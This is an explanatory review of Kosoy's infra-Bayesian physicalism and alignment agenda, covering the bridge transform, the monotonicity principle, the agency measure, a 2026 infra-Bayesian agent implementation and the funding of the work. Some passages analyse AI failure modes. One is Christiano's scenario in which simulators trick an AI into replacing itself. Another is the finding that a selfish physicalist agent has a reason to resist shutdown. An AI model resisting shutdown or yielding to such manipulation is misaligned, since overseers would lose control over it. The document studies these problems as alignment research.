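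Kosoy described one odd consequence to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, her second interview on the AXRP podcast. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI takes seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all its pixels are black, because "all pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of its own observations. A physicist would dismiss the hypothesis, because only an extremely contrived law could make particles everywhere respond to one particular camera.

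Bridge rules could also let outsiders manipulate an AI, as in a scenario proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The inhabitants of a universe with simple laws want to influence ours, so they simulate our AI and write its simulated camera input somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. The AI then has two explanations for what it sees, and the one in which it is inside a simulation needs much shorter bridge rules. If the difference is 100 bits, the prior makes the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Once the AI is convinced, the simulators control what it expects to happen next. They could make it expect a disaster unless it replaces itself with a program of their choosing, and by the time the prediction proved false, it would already have done so. Kosoy admits that this sounds absurd but finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

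### Which programs does the universe run?

A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside, in any suitable terms, such as atoms or fields. It also covers the outputs of programs, because an agent with limited computing power is uncertain about those too. The two uncertainties are linked. If a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the agent may not know the result or what the screen will show, but it knows that they will match. The hypothesis is therefore a joint belief about physics and computation. As in the rest of infra-Bayesianism, it is a set of distributions, except that the weights in each may add up to less than 1.

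The *bridge transform* takes such a belief and determines which programs the universe runs. Informally, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

In a simple example, the universe contains only a lamp, and there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. The transform takes each possible combination of output and lamp state and adds the set of outputs that the physical facts leave open. If this set is {0, 1}, nothing physical depends on the output, so the program is not running. If the set contains only the true output, the program is running. The transform keeps a combination if replacing the true output with any other member of the set gives an output and lamp state that the original belief allows.

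Suppose the lamp is on when the output is 1 and off when it is 0. The combination of output 0, lamp off and the set {0, 1} then fails the test, because replacing 0 with 1 gives "output 1, lamp off", which the belief rules out. The set must therefore be {0}, which means that the universe runs the program. If the lamp is instead always off, "output 1, lamp off" is possible, so {0, 1} passes the test and the program need not be running.

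There are also intermediate cases. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 50% if the output is 0 and 80% if it is 1. A device could produce these figures by ignoring the program 70% of the time and consulting it the other 30%:

| | Lamp on if output is 0 | Lamp on if output is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Device ignores the program (70%) | 50% | 50% |
| Device consults the program (30%) | 0% | 30% |
| Total | 50% | 80% |

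The bridge transform also gives a probability of at least 30% that the program runs. Kosoy and Appel proved that, for any program with two possible outputs, the minimum probability that it runs is the total variation distance between the two physical distributions. For a single lamp, that distance is the difference between 80% and 50%.

With two such programs, P and Q, there are four possible pairs of outputs. If the lamp shows the output of P and is unlit, the pair could be 00 or 01, so the universe runs P but need not run Q. If the lamp is lit exactly when the two outputs are equal, a lit lamp means the pair could be 00 or 11. The physical world then determines that the outputs are equal, but not what either output is. This is why the theory uses sets of possible outputs rather than a list of running programs.

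In general, write y for the outputs of all programs, α for the set of possible outputs that physics leaves open, and x for the physical history. A weighting of the triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform if it meets two conditions:

- It gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
- Take any function s that turns one list of outputs into another. If one replaces every y with s(y), discards the weight wherever s(y) is not in α, and then ignores α, the result belongs to the original belief.

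Ordinary probabilities would not work here. Suppose the lamp is always off and the agent gives each output a probability of one half. Replacing every 1 with 0 would give output 0 a probability of 1, which contradicts the agent's belief. The set {0, 1} would then fail the test, and the program would count as running even though nothing depends on its output. Such an agent would conclude that nearly every program is always running.

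An agent also has to apply the transform to each hypothesis before it averages them. Suppose the lamp shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. The program runs under both. But in an even mixture of the two, the lamp is on half the time whatever the output is, so the transform would not detect the program.

### An agent that looks for itself

An agent is also a program, which takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. A physicalist agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs it. To test whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers two things it might do on seeing one, such as raising its left hand or its right. If the physical world would differ depending on which it does, then under the hypothesis the universe runs the agent's program with a red room as input,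 so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. This search replaces bridge rules.

The number of copies of the agent makes no difference. Kosoy argued to Filan that this number is not well defined. Two servers running the agent in separate rooms may look like two copies, but it is unclear how many copies run on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

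To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program behaves as the policy prescribes, and finds the highest expected loss among them. It then picks the policy for which this loss is lowest. Someone could give the agent false memories by running its program on an invented past, and an agent that took responsibility for its behaviour in such cases could never trust its memory enough to learn. The program therefore must match the policy only on histories in which the universe also ran every earlier step. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative and have one theorem in its favour.

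The agent's loss can depend only on what programs output and which of them the universe runs. An agent that wants diamonds has to care about computations that simulate the physics of diamonds, and it values a simulated diamond as much as a real one. Many people would reject this, but Kosoy accepts it as part of the theory. One benefit is that all physicalist agents have preferences over the same things. As Ogren (2025) points out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, this makes it easy to define when two of them have the same values, which is difficult for agents whose rewards depend on their own observations.

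The theory also has to agree with ordinary infra-Bayesianism where the latter applies. Kosoy and Appel proved that if nothing in the environment simulates the agent, a selfish physicalist agent assigns every policy the same loss as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent would. The losses differ in Newcomb's problem, because Omega simulates the agent to make its prediction, and a selfish physicalist agent also counts the simulated copy's experiences.

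### The monotonicity principle

For the lamp that is always off, the sets {0, 1} and {0} both pass the test. In general, the original bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Combined with the worst-case rule, this has a disturbing consequence.

Suppose the program simulates a person in agony, and the agent assigns a loss of 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. The worst case is always that it runs, so every policy has a worst-case loss of 1 and the agent has no reason to prevent it. If the program instead simulates a happy life and the loss is 1 when it doesn't run, the agent can lower its worst-case loss from 1 to 0 by making sure it runs. The agent therefore acts only on preferences for programs to run.

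The *monotonicity principle* makes this restriction explicit by requiring that the loss never rise when the universe runs more programs. Kosoy's example is an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. If L is its loss, the principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both),

and the same with green in place of red. For a selfish agent, then, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. For an agent that cares about others, no world can be worse than having no world at all, however much misery it contains.

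One reader objected that people can imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how such a theory could describe human values. Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know." About a year after publishing the theory, she still considered this the strongest objection to it. Every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

The restriction does have a rationale. A description of the world in terms of tennis balls and people can be accurate and still leave out programs that a description in terms of atoms may reveal. An agent that had been certain such a program wasn't running would then have been wrong. The original transform rules out this error, because a more detailed or more specific hypothesis only narrows the possibilities.

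Kosoy and Appel considered four responses in 2021. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution did not require them to be. The formalism may be wrong. A preference for death may be a belief about what comes after it, since no agent can be sure that death is the end. Or perhaps one should accept the principle.

They also argued that an AI with this flaw might do little harm in practice. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if a great deal had already gone wrong. They also gave a counterexample, in which an AI looking for a compromise between several users might create a separate world for each. Alice's world could then contain what Bob considers atrocities, and the AI would not count these against the plan. This is a serious exception, because a powerful AI would probably have to serve people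 who disagree.

In 2025, Ogren published a fix, with mathematics by Kosoy. The new *conservative* bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which physics determines as little as possible about programs' outputs, and drops those that differ from others only by adding running programs. For the lamp that is always off, only {0, 1} remains. The agent can then be certain that the program isn't running, so a loss for simulated agony affects its choices.

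A drawback of the repair is that a more specific hypothesis can imply something that a vaguer one ruled out. Suppose there is only one possible physical history and the agent knows nothing about a program's output. The conservative transform then implies that the program is not running. If the agent instead adopts the hypothesis that the output is 0, the transform implies that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way. It is still unclear whether it does, because neither version has a theory of learning.

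Kosoy has also tried the framework on quantum mechanics, whose interpretation physicists still dispute. Her hypothesis gives every measurable quantity a value that follows the standard probabilities, but leaves the correlations between quantities completely open. For a monotonic agent, the worst case is that the universe runs as few programs as possible. Kosoy told Filan that this appears to reproduce the usual predictions without parallel worlds, though she had worked out the details only for simple cases. Gergely Szűcs has since published an article on the subject. If the result holds, it is evidence that the framework can describe real physics, but little evidence about whether an AI that uses it would be safe.

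### What makes a program an agent

An AI that is to act on someone's values has to recognise agents and work out what they want. The 2021 definition measures how well a program G pursues a given goal by comparing it with policies drawn at random from some baseline:

g = −log₂ (the probability that a random policy does at least as well as G).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10 bits. No physicalist agent has infinite g, but Kosoy and Appel expected that g could be as high as one likes and listed a proof of this as future work.

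To find G's goal, one compares the scores of candidate utility functions. The score of a utility function U is g, calculated for U, minus K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. A goal therefore scores well if G is unusually good at achieving it and it takes few bits to state. For example, suppose G is a thermostat's program and the candidate goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. If the goal takes 30 bits to state and one random policy in 2⁵⁰ achieves it as well as the thermostat does, then g is 50 and the score is 50 − 30 = 20.

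The subtraction deals with the old objection that any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. For the thermostat, this goal takes about 60 bits to state, since it has to include the thermostat's whole program. If the baseline favours short programs, a random policy matches the thermostat exactly about once in 2⁶⁰ draws, so the score is about 0.

The choice of baseline is crucial, though. If every sequence of 1,000 yes-or-no actions were equally likely, only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would match, and the contrived goal would score 940. One reader worried that the method might therefore assign a person the sole goal of acting exactly like a copy of their own brain. With a baseline that favours simplicity, this goal should not score highest, but another wrong goal still could.

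*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* develops the same idea into a general measure of agency, for agents with the usual division between themselves and their environment. The measure is based on the goal and prior that best explain a policy without being contrived. A computable policy's score can't exceed the length of its description by more than a constant, so one can think of the score as the number of bits in the description that contribute to agency. Changing the programming language used to measure length also changes the score by at most a constant.

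Kosoy wrote that she did not know much about the measure beyond a few easily checked properties. She conjectured that randomly generated policies are rarely agents, and she did not know how high a policy with only a few internal states could score. Small experiments might have helped to answer such questions. A 2022 proposal called for testing the definition of an agent on small cases, but the status report a year later cites no results from such tests.

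Kosoy has since marked her conjecture about inferring goals as false, though a different version may be true. The conjecture concerned the easiest case, an ideal agent whose prior is already known. It said that if the agent's behaviour is optimal for two computable utility functions, those functions must be essentially the same. So even perfect behaviour may not reveal an agent's goal, and human goals are harder to infer because human behaviour is far from perfect.

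### Physicalist Superimitation step by step

Kosoy proposed the alignment method in 2022 under the name PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The AI looks for its precursors, which are the agents whose actions led to its existence. It then identifies its user among them and helps that user. She later renamed the method Physicalist Superimitation because the AI pursues the user's goals, but better than the user could, for instance by running calculations the user can't. The table gives the simplest version, for a single user.

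| Step | What has to be true | What existed by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For each hypothesis about the universe, find the programs that are agents | The bridge transform finds the right programs, and the agency measure includes people but not simpler things | A bridge transform with proved properties, and an agency measure with few |
| Find the user among them | Exactly one agent has the right causal connection to the AI | An informal idea |
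| Infer what the user values | A person is close enough to having a definite goal, and their program reveals it | A criterion, but no theorem that it finds the right goal |
| Choose the policy that is best for the user, on average over the hypotheses | The AI's prior is close to the user's, and the calculation is feasible | No suitable prior and no algorithm |

The AI identifies the user by tracing cause and effect between programs. One agent influences another if its action changes what the other observes. Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with the user, where the user sees everything the AI outputs and the AI watches the user through a camera. This creates a short causal loop, soon after the AI starts, that it shares with no other agent. The room must not contain another agent, a risk she compares to *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist is fused with an insect that got into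 his machine.

The AI discards any hypothesis that does not contain exactly one user. If a company launches the AI, many people have a similar connection to it, so the AI might discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups for later.

The AI then infers values from the user's program as it was before the AI began to influence it, so it gains nothing by changing the user into someone easier to please. Because it works with the whole program, it can in principle consider what the user would do in situations that never arose, whereas ordinary methods for learning preferences use only observed behaviour. This is an advantage in theory, but it assumes that the AI can find and analyse the program of a human mind.

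Some people object that humans are too inconsistent to have a utility function. Kosoy replies that anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned already assumes that people have values, at least approximately. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers find useful even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a good reason to start with a simple model, but the method also has to recover people's values accurately enough for a very powerful AI to act on them.

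Finally, the AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, judging the outcomes under each hypothesis by the preferences of that hypothesis's user. Kosoy thinks this simple averaging is probably not the best way to combine the possible users' preferences. In a more elaborate version, the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs and looks for a bargain that improves on the averaged policy for every user.

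### Would the AI believe what its user believes?

Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated with the user's beliefs. Even if the user is less well informed than the AI, an AI that starts from the user's beliefs and gathers more evidence should do better by the user's own standards. An AI that starts from very different beliefs might adopt a hypothesis that the user would never accept, including the simulation hypothesis that Christiano's attackers want it to adopt.

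The method's defence against this is the *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture*, which holds that two physicalist agents in the same universe will come to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose someone simulates Alice, who is watching Bob closely, so the simulation has to include Bob. Because Bob is a physicalist, he considers that he might be in the simulation, and he and Alice give that possibility similar credence. If Alice is the AI and Bob the user, the AI shouldn't believe it is in a simulation that the user would dismiss.

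The attackers might succeed with a simulation of Bob too crude for him to recognise as himself. Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the simulation would have to fool the AI, and that the definition of an agent could be broadened to include such imitations. A harder problem is that the argument requires the user to be a physicalist, and it is unclear whether people are. She has considered giving the user, instead of the AI, a privileged position in the AI's hypotheses, but this idea was at a very early stage in 2023. The conjecture is also informal. Physicalist agents choose a whole policy in advance and have no update rule, so "coming to similar beliefs" does not yet have an exact meaning.

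### The missing prior and the missing theory of learning

Every step of the method starts from a prior over hypotheses about the universe. No one has yet found a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world and is practical to compute with. Lists of states, for example, are manageable only for tiny worlds, since ten objects with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states. Kosoy is therefore looking for a language that builds complex hypotheses from simple parts without making them intractable.

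*Infra-Bayesian logic* is one candidate. In ordinary logic, a predicate such as "is red" corresponds to the set of things that are red. In infra-Bayesian logic it corresponds to an infradistribution, so a formula can express a partial and uncertain hypothesis. The higher-order version, which also allows statements about predicates, seems natural for describing how an environment changes, but technical difficulties have left some of its formulas without a defined meaning. The first-order version, which allows statements only about individual things, is fully defined but seems less suited to the environments an agent has to learn. Kosoy also saw hints that the simplest version, which combines whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", might be easier to compute with than its classical counterpart, but this was unclear.

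In a review of the agenda written around the start of 2025, she called the search for such a language "still very much open". Even with a good language, a physicalist agent would have to apply the bridge transform to its hypotheses, and as of 2021 nobody had worked out how much computation that would take.

The other gap, which Ogren considers the largest now that monotonicity has a proposed solution, is that physicalist agents have no regret bounds and no agreed definition of regret. The 2021 work suggests starting with the case where an agent can do a low-loss experiment that reveals which hypothesis is true. Its loss should then be close to that of an agent that knew from the start. Traps rule this out in many universes, so Kosoy has also suggested that the agent should aim to learn the outputs of programs, which it can usually do without irreversible harm by running them.

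Her plan prioritizes these foundations over the alignment method until the foundations are much more advanced. The robust bandit results from 2025 and 2026 belong to this foundational work, but they concern learners that are given a fixed set of actions and outcomes and never have to locate themselves in the world.

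## The first working agents: a 2026 implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published a working agent that stores its beliefs as an infradistribution and updates them by the 2020 rule. They call it the first proof-of-concept implementation of its kind, and the code is public. It covers only problems without memory, such as bandits and simple versions of Newcomb's problem. The paper's title makes a bolder claim, that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical ones in worst-case robustness.

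Thirteen of the fourteen authors took part in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, and the other, Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago, was their mentor. SPAR is a remote, part-time programme that requires no research experience. Its spring round lasted three months, and projects typically took 5 to 20 hours a week. The paper was accepted by *Finding the Frame*, a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC), and its topic suits the workshop's focus on questioning the basic concepts of reinforcement learning. Acceptance is only weak evidence of quality, though, because the call for papers, Dave's *RLC Workshop* (2026), invited all submissions to the poster session. The problems are small enough for a reader to work out most of the results by hand, which is a better check.

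### Beliefs as a short list

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, but most of them never determine the worst case. The program can drop any a-measure that values every payoff at least as highly as another one does. It can also drop any a-measure that is a mixture of two others, because the mixture's value is never below the lower of their two values. Only the corners of the set remain, and in these problems there are finitely many.

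The program builds its lists from single a-measures in two ways. A *classical mixture* averages hypotheses using prior weights. A *Knightian mixture* puts their a-measures on one list without weights. Suppose a lever pays 1 with probability 0.3 under one hypothesis and 0.7 under another. A classical mixture with equal weights is a single a-measure, under which the lever's value is 0.5. The Knightian mixture keeps both a-measures, and the lever's value is 0.3, the lower of the two expected payoffs. The program can nest these operations, so an agent can have Knightian uncertainty about which of several ordinary priors to use.

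Classical mixtures can make the list very long because they need every combination of one a-measure from each hypothesis. Ten hypotheses with two corners each can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Aryal and colleagues restrict their agent to small hypothesis spaces.

The program also needs a compact way to store what has happened. The order of outcomes doesn't matter in these bandits, so for each arm it keeps only the number of pulls, N, and the number of rewards, R. Each a-measure contains a list of possible reward probabilities pᵢ with weights cᵢ, and it gives the record a probability equal to the sum of

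cᵢ × pᵢ^R × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−R).

With equal weights on reward probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the formula gives two rewards in three pulls a probability of 0.105. The 0.7 hypothesis contributes 70% of this, so ordinary Bayesian learning inside a single a-measure predicts a reward on the next pull with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

On each turn the agent goes through three steps:

1. It calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a fixed list, which can include randomised policies.
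2. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value and draws an action from it. The environment receives both the policy and the action, so the program can simulate a predictor.
3. It applies the update rule to the list.

To test the code, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent. They ran both agents on four two-armed bandits with the same random numbers, and the results matched exactly, as the theory requires. But this is a weak test of the constants that the update rule adds, because they cannot affect decisions when there is only one a-measure.

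### Two arms with overlapping ranges

In the next experiment, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism sets new reward probabilities for the two arms before every pull, so the agent can't learn them. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is greatest, at 0.3 per pull, if the first arm yields an average of 0.7 and the second 0.4. An agent that always pulls the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 per pull, because that arm may yield 0.3 while the second yields 0.8. Over 100 pulls, the greatest possible regret is 30 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 50 for the other.

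Each classical agent in this comparison started out certain that the probabilities were at one particular corner of the allowed region. An agent certain of 0.7 and 0.4 will pull the first arm forever, whatever happens. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a classical agent could have a different prior, and that a uniform one would favour the second arm because the midpoints of the two ranges are 0.5 and 0.6. The experiment therefore shows that a Bayesian with a badly chosen prior can do worse than a maximin agent, but not that one with a sensible prior would.

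The infra-Bayesian agent also stays with the second arm if the first gives a higher reward every time. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched. But standard algorithms for adversarial bandits already handle this threat by choosing between the arms at random and gradually favouring the one that has yielded more. Over T pulls, their total reward falls short of the better arm's by an amount that grows only as √T. Since the second arm always averages at least 0.4, such an algorithm would also average nearly 0.4 per pull in the worst case over a long run, and nearly 0.7 if the first arm kept yielding 0.7. The experiment did not include such an algorithm, which would have been a much stronger baseline.

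Aryal and colleagues list their agent's regret, which grows in proportion to the number of pulls, as a limitation. They measure classical regret, whereas the √T bounds for robust bandits apply to regret relative to the best worst-case value. Relative to that value, 0.4 in this experiment, the agent has no regret.

### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent may randomise. If it takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability

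q = αp + (1 − α)(1 − p).

The agent's expected reward is 10q + (1 − p), since it gains an extra 1 whenever it takes both boxes. Always taking one box therefore yields 10α, and always taking both yields 11 − 10α. The two are equal at α = 0.55, where each yields 5.5. Above this accuracy, always taking one box is best; below it, always taking both is. Randomising never beats the better of the two, because the expected reward is linear in p. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy.

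The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The formula for q contains the agent's policy, so any program that used it to maximise expected reward over policies would have made the same choices. The experiment shows the benefit of evaluating whole policies, but Knightian uncertainty seems to play no part in the result.

Evaluating whole policies is still an advantage over many ordinary learning agents, which estimate the value of each action separately. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and colleagues that such agents can settle only on *ratifiable* policies, meaning policies that still look best after the environment has responded to them. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is not ratifiable, because the opaque box is full and taking both boxes would yield $11 instead of $10. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because the opaque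 box is empty and taking both yields $1 instead of $0. An agent of this type could therefore end up with $1 where the infra-Bayesian agent gets $10.

The claim to outperform classical decision theories is weaker, because evidential decision theory also recommends one-boxing when the predictor is accurate enough. Aryal and colleagues argue that it does so for the wrong reason and can fail in similar problems. They may be right, but experiments on Newcomb's problem cannot show this because the two agents behave identically there, whereas XOR blackmail would have distinguished them. Aryal and colleagues also report optimal behaviour on other problems, including Death in Damascus, in which a traveller tries to avoid Death, who has predicted which city the traveller will choose. The best policy in some of these problems is to randomise.

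### The trap bandit

The last experiment is the most informative because the agent can learn something and caution can reduce its reward. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world there are no penalties, but in a risky world each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of incurring a penalty of 1,000.

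The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky. Some are greedy and always choose the arm with the highest expected reward, while others use Thompson sampling and act on a randomly drawn hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues compared the agents in two settings, with 99% of worlds risky in one and 1% in the other. They measured regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

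| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 624.0 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 99% | 8.0% | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 580.8 | 950.4 |
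| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 7.6 |

The paper does not state the chance of catastrophe per pull or the length of a run, but its figures are consistent with a 1% chance and 100 pulls. On those assumptions, the trapped arm averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 a pull, against 0.3 for the other arm, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret. The median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one such pull. At first the cautious agents can't tell the arms apart. If the first arm they try gives a reward, it is probably the higher-reward arm, and therefore the trap, so they switch to the other.

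The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior instead finds the higher-reward arm and keeps pulling it until a catastrophe proves that the world is risky. If each pull has a 1% chance of catastrophe, there is an even chance of one within about 69 pulls. The median regret of 624 is consistent with this, as it corresponds to 65 pulls of that arm.

This failure is real, but only an extreme prior produces it. A Bayesian that gives risky worlds a probability r values the better-paying arm at 0.7 − 10r a pull, which is less than the other arm's 0.3 whenever r is above 0.04. A greedy Bayesian that considered safe and risky worlds equally likely would therefore have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment used only priors of 1% and 99%, which are on opposite sides of this threshold.

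When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent does much worse than the Bayesian one. It works out which arm gives more reward and then avoids it, losing 0.4 a pull on about 99 of the 100 pulls. The arm it prefers behaves the same in safe and risky worlds, so it gets no evidence that the danger is absent. The Bayesian agent's median regret of 0.4 leaves out its rare disasters, but the agent still does better when they are included. It would lose roughly 600 in each risky world, but only 1% of worlds are risky, so this adds about 6 to its average regret.

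Under the Knightian approach, the agent therefore guards against a catastrophe no matter how much reward it gives up. Aryal and colleagues have in mind cases where the catastrophe is unacceptable and nobody can estimate its probability. The approach may be sensible there, because the designer doesn't have to decide whether the risk is above or below 4%.

But the designer still has to decide which dangers to include, and adding one can make the agent less safe in the world it is actually in. Suppose the Knightian mixture also contained worlds in which the lower-reward arm was the trap. Once the agent knew which arm gave the higher reward, its worst-case values would be −9.3 for that arm and 0.3 − 10 = −9.7 for the other. It would then choose the higher-reward arm, which is the trap in almost every world of the first setting.

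### How far the title's claim holds

The paper's introduction presents infra-Bayesianism as a remedy for worlds outside the agent's hypothesis class, but in the experiments the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are always true. The reward probabilities stay within the ranges it was given, every world in the trap bandit is either safe or risky in the way it expects, and it knows the rules of Newcomb's problem. Only the Bayesian agents have false or badly weighted beliefs. A fairer test would put both kinds of agent in a world that neither had been told about, such as a bandit whose rewards sometimes leave the stated range.

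The experiments also don't show what the update rule contributes, because none of them compares it with the simpler method of updating each distribution separately, which can make an agent reverse its plans. In the trap bandit, the simpler method would probably lead to the same choices, because the risky world is the worst case for either arm. Aryal and colleagues didn't compare their agent with robust reinforcement learning either, although they discuss it as closely related work.

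So the title is true of the Bayesian agents in the paper, but too broad as a statement about classical reinforcement learning. The implementation shows that a program can store, combine and update infradistributions in small problems. Other researchers can also use the code to replace the priors, add stronger opponents or try the decision problems that the paper leaves out.

Kosoy wrote in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that before trusting an AI to be aligned, she would want the theory's "modeling assumptions validated by computational experiments", among other evidence. The 2026 experiments test only whether a program behaves as the mathematics predicts when the assumptions hold, not whether those assumptions are true of any real environment.

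The largest practical gap is that the agent has no states, so its actions never change the situation it faces next. It also handles only finitely many outcomes and uses no neural networks or other methods of generalising between situations. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* already covers the theory of problems with states. Aryal and colleagues wrote that some of their planned work was already under way, and gave priority to decisions over many steps under Knightian uncertainty. No follow-up paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

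## Grants, reviewers and explainers: how outsiders have judged the work

An outsider can ask four separate questions about any result of the agenda:

- Correctness: is the proof right?
- Novelty: is the theorem new?
- Fit: do the definitions capture the idea behind them?
- Relevance: does the result reduce the risk from AI?

A result that does well on one criterion, such as correctness, may do badly on another, such as originality. The 2020 update rule is correct, but economists had published an equivalent rule in 1993. The original bridge transform had proven properties and no obvious precedent, but its agents had no reason to prevent a simulation of agony, so it was a poor model of caring about others. An agent could keep touching a hot stove and still satisfy the regret bounds that Matolcsi examined. Relevance is the hardest criterion to judge because it depends on how people will build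 AI as well as on the mathematics.

Kosoy and Appel reported the first two of these problems themselves, which is to their credit, but outsiders also need checks that do not depend on the researchers' candour.

### What the grants show

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work to improve the distant future, gave Kosoy $100,000 in November 2020, three months after she and Appel announced infra-Bayesianism. It was the largest grant of the regular round and made up more than a quarter of the money awarded. In the fund's *November 2020* (2020), the evaluator, Oliver Habryka, wrote that he had not had the chance to understand the agenda fully and had relied mainly on references. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, and the Future of Humanity Institute, then at Oxford, gave strongly positive references, as did a few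 independent researchers. Almost all of them thought the agenda worth pursuing, though not all thought it the most promising direction in the field. Habryka was more excited about this grant than about any other the fund made that round.

His own evidence came from Kosoy's earlier work on inferring goals from behaviour and on quantilization, a way of limiting how hard an AI optimises, and from her critiques of other people's research, which he admired. This is good evidence about the researcher, and a reason to think useful results are more likely. But it is not evidence about whether any given theorem is correct or any given definition is good.

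The fund later gave her another $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, while MIRI paid the other half. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that Habryka was again the evaluator and again had mostly indirect evidence. He had found nobody else who could explain the work to him fairly straightforwardly. His best guess was that it would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, and so help researchers choose between approaches to alignment. He did not particularly trust this prediction because he was deferring so heavily to others.

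A grant on its own is modest evidence. Around the time of the second grant, the fund accepted half of the applications that it did not reject at first sight. The references are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how many of the referees had worked through the mathematics, and Habryka did not give a number. In April 2022 the fund took a more direct approach and paid Jack Ryan $25,000 to evaluate agendas in alignment theory. The closest thing to such an evaluation of the learning-theoretic agenda is still Matolcsi's.

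Some of the people who judged the work also had ties to those who paid for it. MIRI researchers supplied references in 2020, and MIRI later became a funder. The Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for AXRP, where Kosoy gave an introduction to her ideas that Habryka had heard was the easiest. The fund also gave $316,000 to MATS, the programme in which Matolcsi wrote his audit. Its *May 2021* (2021) lists $60,000 for Adam Shimi, who had written an early introduction to infra-Bayesianism. These checks still have some value, and Matolcsi's conclusions were not flattering. But several favourable opinions from one small community are weaker evidence than the same number from unconnected people.

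CORAL's funding has since become broader. In its appeal for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy put the group's spending over the previous year at about $400,000. It came from five sources:

- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research
- a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes
- the Long-Term Future Fund
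- MIRI
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge support from ARIA and Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. ARIA's support is the clearest sign of interest from outside the alignment community. Coefficient Giving is less independent of the Long-Term Future Fund than it looks, because it supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022.

The appeal raised no money. Kosoy made it on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to support, when CORAL consisted of herself and Appel. Pathak has since joined, so the group found a third researcher anyway. The failure is weak evidence about the theory, because the request attracted no comments and donors may not have noticed it. The risks Kosoy listed are more informative. CORAL might fail to find a suitable person, might hire someone without the necessary skill, or might choose a research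 direction that didn't work out. She did not separately mention the risk that the research would succeed as mathematics but make no difference to AI safety, which is the risk an outside donor is least able to assess.

### The cost of entry

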